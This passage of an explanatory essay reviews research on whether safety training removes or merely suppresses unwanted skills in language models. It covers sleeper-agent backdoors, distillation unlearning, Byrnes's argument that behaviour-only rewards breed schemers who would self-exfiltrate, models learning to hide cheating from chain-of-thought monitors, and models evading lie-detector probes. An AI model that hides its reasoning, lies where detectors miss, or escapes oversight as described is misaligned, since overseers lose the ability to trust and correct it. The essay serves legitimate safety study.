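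Most of the effect came from small shifts in activation across all the units of this type. After DPO, slightly more than half the units pushed less towards toxicity and the rest pushed more, with the net effect of making the text less toxic. Some of the reduction came from increased activation in units that push away from toxicity. When Yang and colleagues changed the activations of all four groups of units that contributed to the reduction, toxicity fell about as far as under DPO, and further in two of the models.

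This revision weakens the idea that training switches off a few bad units, but it doesn't support the idea that training dismantles them. The cosine similarity between the units' output weights before and after DPO was again 0.99. Gradients reached the whole network, as optimists expect, but made only small changes throughout it. DPO may be partly responsible for the changes being small, since it also discourages the model from moving far from its original predictions.

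### Matching the outputs without losing the skill

If training only suppresses a skill, a little further training should bring it back. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps. The loss and gradients were largest on the first few tokens, where safety training had changed the model most. But safety training doesn't aim to make a model forget, and a safety-trained model's outputs still differ from those of a model that never had the skill.

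Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested a much stronger form of output training. They pretrained a reference model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model of the same design, the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained the reference model to match the oracle's output probabilities on both languages, a method called distillation, until the difference was close to zero. For comparison, they trained a network with random starting weights in the same way.

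Finally, they trained all three models on Korean text for 500 steps at several learning rates and compared the fastest relearning they could get from each.

| Model | Starting weights | What it trained on | Relearning Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Random | English text | Slow |
| Student from the reference model | Weights that already encode Korean | The oracle's outputs | Fast |
| Student from random weights | Random | The oracle's outputs | Slow, close to the oracle |

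The result was similar in a second setting, where the reference model could do all four arithmetic operations and the oracle had not learned multiplication or division.

The two students were distilled toward the same output target, one starting from the reference weights and the other from random weights. They ended with nearly the same outputs, so their losses were nearly equal. Only the student that started from the reference weights relearned Korean quickly, while the other behaved like a model that had never seen it. The output target therefore determined the students' behavior at the end of distillation, but their response to further gradient updates depended on their starting weights.

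A model with two weights shows how training can remove a skill from the output while leaving most of its circuit in place. On an input of 1, the skill's output is v·w, where w detects the input and v passes the result on. The model starts with w = 2 and v = 0.5, so its output is 1. Training it to output 0 in very small steps keeps w² − v² at 3.75, so it ends with v = 0 and w = 1.94. The detector is almost intact, and only its link to the output is gone. A second model that never had the skill, with w = 0.1 and v = 0, also outputs 0. If both models then train towards an output of 1 with a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises the first model's output to 0.375 and the second's to 0.001.

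In a large model, the remains of a skill may be spread over many weights, and fast relearning doesn't show exactly what survived. Korean text could have taught the reference model general features that help it relearn Korean, even if no complete Korean circuit remained. The experiment also used a tiny model and tested a skill that half the pretraining data had taught, whereas a hidden goal might take up far less of the network.

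Distilling into a fresh student is useful even when no oracle exists. Lee, Foote and colleagues suppressed an unwanted skill in reference models with standard unlearning methods, then distilled the results into networks with random weights. The students relearned the skill much more slowly than the suppressed models, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The teacher still had the suppressed skill, but the student received only its outputs and did not share its starting weights. In subliminal learning, shared starting weights make the transfer of hidden traits much stronger. Distillation worked less well when the teacher's unlearning was poor. In arithmetic, one method left the teacher with 6.8% accuracy on the unwanted operations and only 62% on those it was meant to keep, compared with 1.3% and 80% for a better method.

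The influence of the old weights is also a matter of degree. The researchers shrank every weight of a suppressed model, added random noise, and then distilled the suppressed model's outputs into this damaged copy. The copy keeps 80% of each old weight when the mixing value α is 0.2, and none when α is 1. Larger values made the model more resistant to relearning but required more training to restore the wanted skills. Resistance rose roughly linearly with α in the language setting, while in arithmetic the gains were meaningful only from about 0.55. At the strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation. This gradual response is good evidence that the old weights speed up relearning.

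The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, a real pretrained model with two billion weights, and a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity. The method made the knowledge harder to restore but lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee, Foote and colleagues suspect they distilled for too short a time, using data equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining text.

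Critics see the student with the old weights as a warning that a model can produce nearly perfect outputs and still have an unwanted ability. The fresh student is evidence for the optimists' claim that training doesn't build circuits the scored outputs never require. A pretrained language model entering safety training is like the student with the old weights, so the optimists' claim would have to apply to what pretraining builds.

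### When further training changes the mechanism

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) reported that hidden behaviour deliberately planted in language models could survive standard safety training. Later replications have had mixed results. In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, researchers planted a simple response to a fixed cue in five versions of two Llama models. Further training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed it from one version and failed to remove it from the other four. Training on answers in the style of a pirate removed it from three and mostly removed it from a fourth. But the behaviour came back when the researchers trained a model to talk normally again, so the pirate training had probably only suppressed it.

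In other runs, the behaviour disappeared early in the further training and returned later. The outcome also depended on the model, the optimiser and how the researchers planted the behaviour, and some of these effects were the opposite of what Anthropic found. Ordinary helpful training did remove similar behaviours from three models that other groups had built. Finding no trace of a planted behaviour at one point in training is therefore weak evidence that its circuit has gone.

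Training can also put an old circuit to a new use. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) follows a circuit through the stages of post-training and finds that these stages tune a mechanism the pretrained model already had. According to the paper, earlier studies often found that fine-tuning strengthened, wrapped or bypassed existing mechanisms.

The circuits formed in pretraining can determine how precisely later training works. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) trained small models on related copying tasks and then taught them to refuse one of the tasks. After a balanced pretraining curriculum, refusal training repurposed a mechanism that several tasks shared, which appears to be why the models also refused tasks they should have done. After an imbalanced curriculum, the directions for different tasks were more separate inside the model, and refusal used a wider set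 of components. In both cases, refusal training reused existing circuits and changed how they affected the output.

The clearest case of removal in ordinary training is still Varma and colleagues' modular addition, where a memorising circuit that needed smaller weights replaced the general rule. Safety training creates much less of this pressure. It is usually short compared with pretraining, and Young notes that the standard methods include a penalty for moving away from the base model's predictions. The penalty preserves useful abilities, but it also favours small adjustments to old circuits over replacing them.

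## What changes when the loss also scores internal computation

Safety training leaves many old circuits in place partly because the loss doesn't score them. But developers choose what the loss scores, and they could add a penalty for written reasoning about cheating, or for activations that resemble those of a model that is lying. Weight decay is already a penalty that doesn't depend on outputs, but it treats all weights alike, regardless of what they do. If a penalty could distinguish a schemer's internals from an honest model's, the two models would have different losses even when they gave the same answers, and the premise of the critics' main argument would be false.

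### Rewards that depend only on behaviour

In *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes calls a reward behaviourist if it depends only on a model's visible actions and their effects on the world. Examples include a game score and a grader's score for a chatbot's answer. Byrnes argues that such rewards will eventually produce schemers, because punishing theft can't be told apart from punishing getting caught on the basis of visible behaviour alone.

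Suppose a model has 100 chances to break a rule, and the grader would notice in 90 of them. Following the rule earns 1, breaking it unnoticed earns 2, and getting caught earns −1. A model that always follows the rule earns 100, one that always breaks it earns −70, and one that breaks it only when the grader won't notice earns 110. Even if the grader would notice in 99 cases, the selective rule-breaker earns 101. The schemer therefore scores higher than the honest model here, whereas in the critics' usual argument the two tie.

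Byrnes's example is an AI in a laboratory that would secretly copy itself onto the internet if it were sure of getting away with it. The copy would be a "friend on the outside" that could gather money and computers, which would help with almost any goal. Byrnes mainly has in mind future systems that learn the way brains do. Byrnes thinks the argument would apply to language models if most of their ability came from reinforcement learning, but that this was not yet true of 2025 models.

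Developers could set traps and punish models that fall for them. Byrnes compares such a model to a prisoner punished for several escape attempts, who still wants to escape and will leave if a riot opens the gates. The prisoner has only learned which attempts fail. But he wanted freedom before he was punished, and punishment changes his wishes only through what he learns from it. Gradient descent directly changes the weights behind a failed attempt. That update could weaken a general tendency to break rules, or it could make the model better at detecting when someone is watching. The reward is the same in both cases, so the result depends on how sensitive the model's output is to each weight.

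Another objection is that "follow the rules" is simpler than the same rule with an exception for unwatched moments. Byrnes answers that game-playing agents easily learn to avoid Pac-Man's ghosts except when the ghosts turn blue, and that simplicity only matters when two rules score equally well. Here they don't, because the model has been rewarded for unnoticed rule-breaking. That answer is weaker when the grader catches nearly all rule-breaking. In the example with 99 cases out of 100, the exception is worth one point in a hundred, and a model might never discover it.

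A commenter on the post points out that training rewards what a model did over a limited period, so a plot that succeeds after that period gets no reward. Byrnes responds that people can plan further ahead than they have lived, as when a ten-year-old plans a thirty-year career. Another commenter expects the training period to grow to a year or more as developers train models on longer tasks.

Graders could also improve alongside the model. Byrnes concedes that AI assistants might catch a model's sneaky habits early, but doubts that they would catch everything. The first commenter says the assistants need only be good enough that the model can't exploit them systematically. Byrnes then makes a narrower claim, that the model would like to escape if it were certain of success, just as a child who enjoys climbing trees would like to go to space. Byrnes adds that the model may never get the chance.

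Rewards on thoughts would not necessarily work. Byrnes believes that human morality and social feeling depend on innate rewards that respond to a person's thoughts, but the post does not explain how a similar reward would prevent scheming in AI. Byrnes also thinks some rewards on thoughts, such as a reward for curiosity, make the problem worse. One commenter adds that an imperfect detector of thoughts teaches a model the same thing as an imperfect grader, because the model can fake the internal signs of sincerity, and Byrnes partly agrees.

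### A scored activation behaves like an output

Suppose developers add a detector's reading to the loss:

loss = error on the answer + λ × penalty on the detector's reading

For training purposes, the activation that the detector reads is now another output. It has its own error signal, which is zero once the detector's reading reaches its target. Any weights that give the right answers and the right reading have zero loss, whatever the rest of the network does. Fewer solutions have zero loss than before, but some may still be schemers.

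For example, let the output be the sum of three contributions, with a target of 1. A hidden plan contributes 0.9 through a unit that the detector reads and 0.1 through a unit that it misses. An honest route initially contributes nothing. The penalty is half the square of the detected contribution, and for simplicity training adjusts the three contributions directly. The penalty pushes the detected contribution down, the output falls below 1, and the resulting error raises the other two equally. With very small steps, training ends with the plan contributing 0.55 through the undetected unit and the honest route contributing 0.45. The detector reads zero and the output equals the target, but the plan still supplies more than half of the output.

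A fully honest network, with contributions of 0, 0 and 1, has the same loss. Which solution training reaches depends on the gradient. If the output were three times as sensitive to the honest route's weight as to the plan's, training would end with the honest route at 0.81 and the plan at 0.19. A detector that read both of the plan's units would rule out the hidden route, so much depends on how fully the detector covers the plan.

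### Penalties on written reasoning

A model's written reasoning is text that the model produces, so a penalty on it scores another output and not the computation behind it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on coding tasks that it could cheat on, and used a second model to check its reasoning for signs of cheating. When they added the second model's verdict to the reward, a little training made the coding model both more capable and better behaved. With more training, it learned to leave its intention to cheat out of its reasoning but still cheated at a significant rate.

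Google did something similar by accident in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how a penalty for shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning. During training, words associated with cheating became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures are from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

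If those features track the amount of cheating, it rose from 100 cases at the start to 126 at the end, and the cases the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. The number it did mention would then have fallen only from about 89 to about 80, so most of the 61% drop came from the model writing less about each case. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning from the grader, the model talked about cheating roughly as much throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although scoring only the answers can also affect the reasoning.

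In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research criticises Anthropic for repeated accidents of the same kind. CoT stands for chain of thought, a model's written reasoning. Developers who trust misleading reasoning may mistake deliberate misbehaviour for an error, and later models that learn from the same reasoning may inherit the habit. Redwood Research adds that Anthropic did not rely much on reading its models' reasoning when it assessed their risks.

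Penalties on reasoning don't always have this effect. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) separates the reward on the final output from the reward on the reasoning text. The two conflict when the text can't describe the computation that earns the first reward and still earn the second. If the tests reward cheating and a monitor punishes any mention of it, the model can satisfy both only by cheating silently. A reward for reasoning in capital letters causes no conflict, because the model can still describe its cheating in capitals. A reward for sound steps can even help, because a model that writes sound steps is more likely to reach a correct answer.

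Kaufmann and colleagues tested this on two tasks, tracking a series of coin flips and putting backdoors into code. The reasoning became much harder to monitor under conflicting rewards but stayed readable under other rewards. In the coin task, a penalty on length made the model abbreviate until a reader could no longer tell what it was reasoning about. Training with conflicting rewards was also much harder, which may explain why some earlier experiments found no hiding.

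Their classification is less helpful for scheming. A schemer's plan isn't necessary for a high score, because an honest model could earn the same score. So penalizing reasoning about the plan doesn't conflict with the output reward in their sense, and nothing forces the model to hide the plan. Training could satisfy both rewards by removing the plan or only the mention of it.

### Training against detectors that read activations

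A lie detector is usually a probe, a simple classifier that researchers fit to a network's activations. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) introduces a dataset of 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer admits the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

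They trained a probe on the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using true labels for 5% of the data, and the probe then helped label the rest for training. An undetected lie scored 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1, so the highest-scoring model would lie whenever it could fool the probe. They trained some models with GRPO, in which the model generates its own answers and a reward model fitted to the labels scores them, and others with DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of answers.

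| Training method | Lies the probe caught in labelling | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the models switched to lying almost all the time once the probe caught fewer than about 70% of lies. Lying without regard to the probe would earn 2 × (1 − p) − p, or 2 − 3p, when the probe catches a share p of lies. This beats the 1 earned for honesty only when p is below a third, and at 70% it comes to −0.1. The GRPO models must therefore have learned which lies the probe would miss. Models trained with DPO could not try out different wordings, and their rate of lying rose only gradually as the probe got worse.

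The labels favoured undetected lies over the truth in all of these runs, so the labelling rule alone doesn't explain why some models became honest. Cundy and Gleave suggest that when the probe was accurate, the reward model saw too few undetected lies to learn that the labels favoured them. A penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions also helped. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, weak penalties led to about 90% undetected lies, often in a strange fixed template, while stronger ones pushed lying towards zero. In one evasive GRPO model, lies also got higher probe scores than honest answers, so a stricter threshold would have caught many of them but raised more false alarms.

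In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire had better results with a different target. They trained probes on Gemma-3-12B's activations to predict which of its factual claims were false, using labels from a stronger model with web search. When a probe flagged a claim, the model had to maintain, retract or correct it. Two other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and the scores were used as rewards. The whole system made 58% fewer false claims. Only 10 points of this came from the trained model on its own, while 35 came from placing the corrections in the text as the model wrote, which led it to make fewer false claims afterwards, and 13 from the corrections themselves.

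The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it had not simply become cautious. The probes that supplied the reward worked as well on its activations as on the original model's. This is evidence that it did not learn to evade the probes, though Prasad and colleagues accept that more training might change the result. The same stronger model supplied both the labels and the final scores, so they checked its judgements by hand.

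Neither experiment scored the activations of the model being trained. Cundy and Gleave used their probe only to label answers already in the dataset, and the reward model that scored new answers under GRPO read only the text of those answers. Prasad and colleagues ran their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the new model's text. In both experiments, two models with the same outputs would have had the same loss whatever happened inside them, so in Byrnes's terms the training was still behaviourist.

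A penalty on the trained model's own activations would make the loss score internal computation, but it would also give every weight a gradient toward lowering the penalty. A small shift could be enough to lower a linear probe's reading, because the probe measures a single direction among thousands. Safety training on GPT-2 had already produced small shifts that suppressed toxic units without removing them. Prasad and colleagues froze the probed model for this reason, citing Bailey and colleagues (2024) for the common concern that a model trained against such a monitor will learn to evade it.

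### Changing the activations while the loss reads only outputs

Developers can also intervene on activations during training without scoring them. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues found directions in two language models' activations that correspond to traits such as malice, sycophancy and making things up. After fine-tuning, the shift along a trait's direction correlated with how strongly a model showed the trait, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97. They then added the unwanted direction during fine-tuning and stopped adding it afterwards, a method they call preventative steering. The fine-tuned models picked up less of the trait and kept more of their general knowledge than models steered only after training.

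Adding a malice direction to a model's activations during training can help prevent malice because it reduces the error that training corrects. Suppose the training answers call for a trait at strength 1, and the model starts at 0. Ordinary training raises the model's own strength to 1. If developers add 0.8 during training, the model is only 0.2 short, so its own strength rises to 0.2 and stays there when they remove the addition. Inoculation prompting works in much the same way, but with an instruction instead of an added direction.

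*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt, Juang et al., 2025) introduced a method in which researchers identify directions that represent unwanted concepts and delete them from the activations throughout fine-tuning. In tests on emergent misalignment, the method reduced misaligned answers about tenfold without changing the training data or harming performance on the task.

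Ablation acts mainly through the sensitivities. For example, the model f = w1·x1 + w2·x2 can be trained from zero on the input (1, 1) with target 1, where x1 is the unwanted concept. Ordinary training ends with weights (0.5, 0.5). If developers delete x1 during training, the output is not sensitive to w1, so w1 gets no gradient and training ends at (0, 1). The finished model ignores the concept even after the developers stop deleting it.

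But if w1 had been 0.4 at the start, it would still be 0.4 at the end, and the finished model would return 1.4 on the training input. Ablation can prevent training from building a new dependence on a concept, but it also keeps the gradient from changing an existing one. So the method is better suited to fine-tuning that might introduce a bad trait than to retraining a model that already schemes.

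Neither method rewards a model for avoiding detection, so there is no direct pressure to hide a concept. But the model is still trained to fit the data, and if the training answers require the unwanted behaviour, gradient descent may rebuild it along directions the developers haven't identified. Both methods also need someone to find the right directions first.

### Whether developers should train on internals at all

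Some AI safety researchers call training on a model's internals "the most forbidden technique". Developers need detectors to find out whether training has gone wrong, and these researchers worry that training a model against a detector might make the detector useless. If it then found no problem, developers couldn't tell whether the model was honest or evading it.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Nanda doesn't know whether developers of the most advanced models should use such methods, but thinks it would be a mistake not to do the research that could settle the question. The methods might greatly help safety, and they are so hard to fit into current training systems that Nanda sees little immediate risk or benefit.

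Cost may determine whether developers train this way before research settles whether they should. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on computing rewards over 300 training steps, and estimate that using the stronger model with web search would have cost about $344,000. Cundy and Gleave expect developers to adopt similar methods to save money, although they think optimising against a monitor is generally unwise. They recommend probes that catch more than 90% of lies, training methods that give the model less room to explore, strong pressure to stay close to a trusted model, and separate detectors that play no part in training. The separate detectors can reveal evasion only if developers don't also use them to decide which training runs to keep, since that would be another form of selection.

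It is uncertain how this scales. Cundy and Gleave found that probes separate lies from truth better in larger models, but they also expect larger models to need fewer examples to discover which lies get past the probe. Developers of reasoning models increasingly use weak penalties for moving away from the original model, and weak penalties led to evasion in Cundy and Gleave's experiments. Rare deception is harder still, because developers may have too few real examples to fit a probe to and would have to use lies from other sources. Nobody knows how well such a probe would recognise a schemer's lies.
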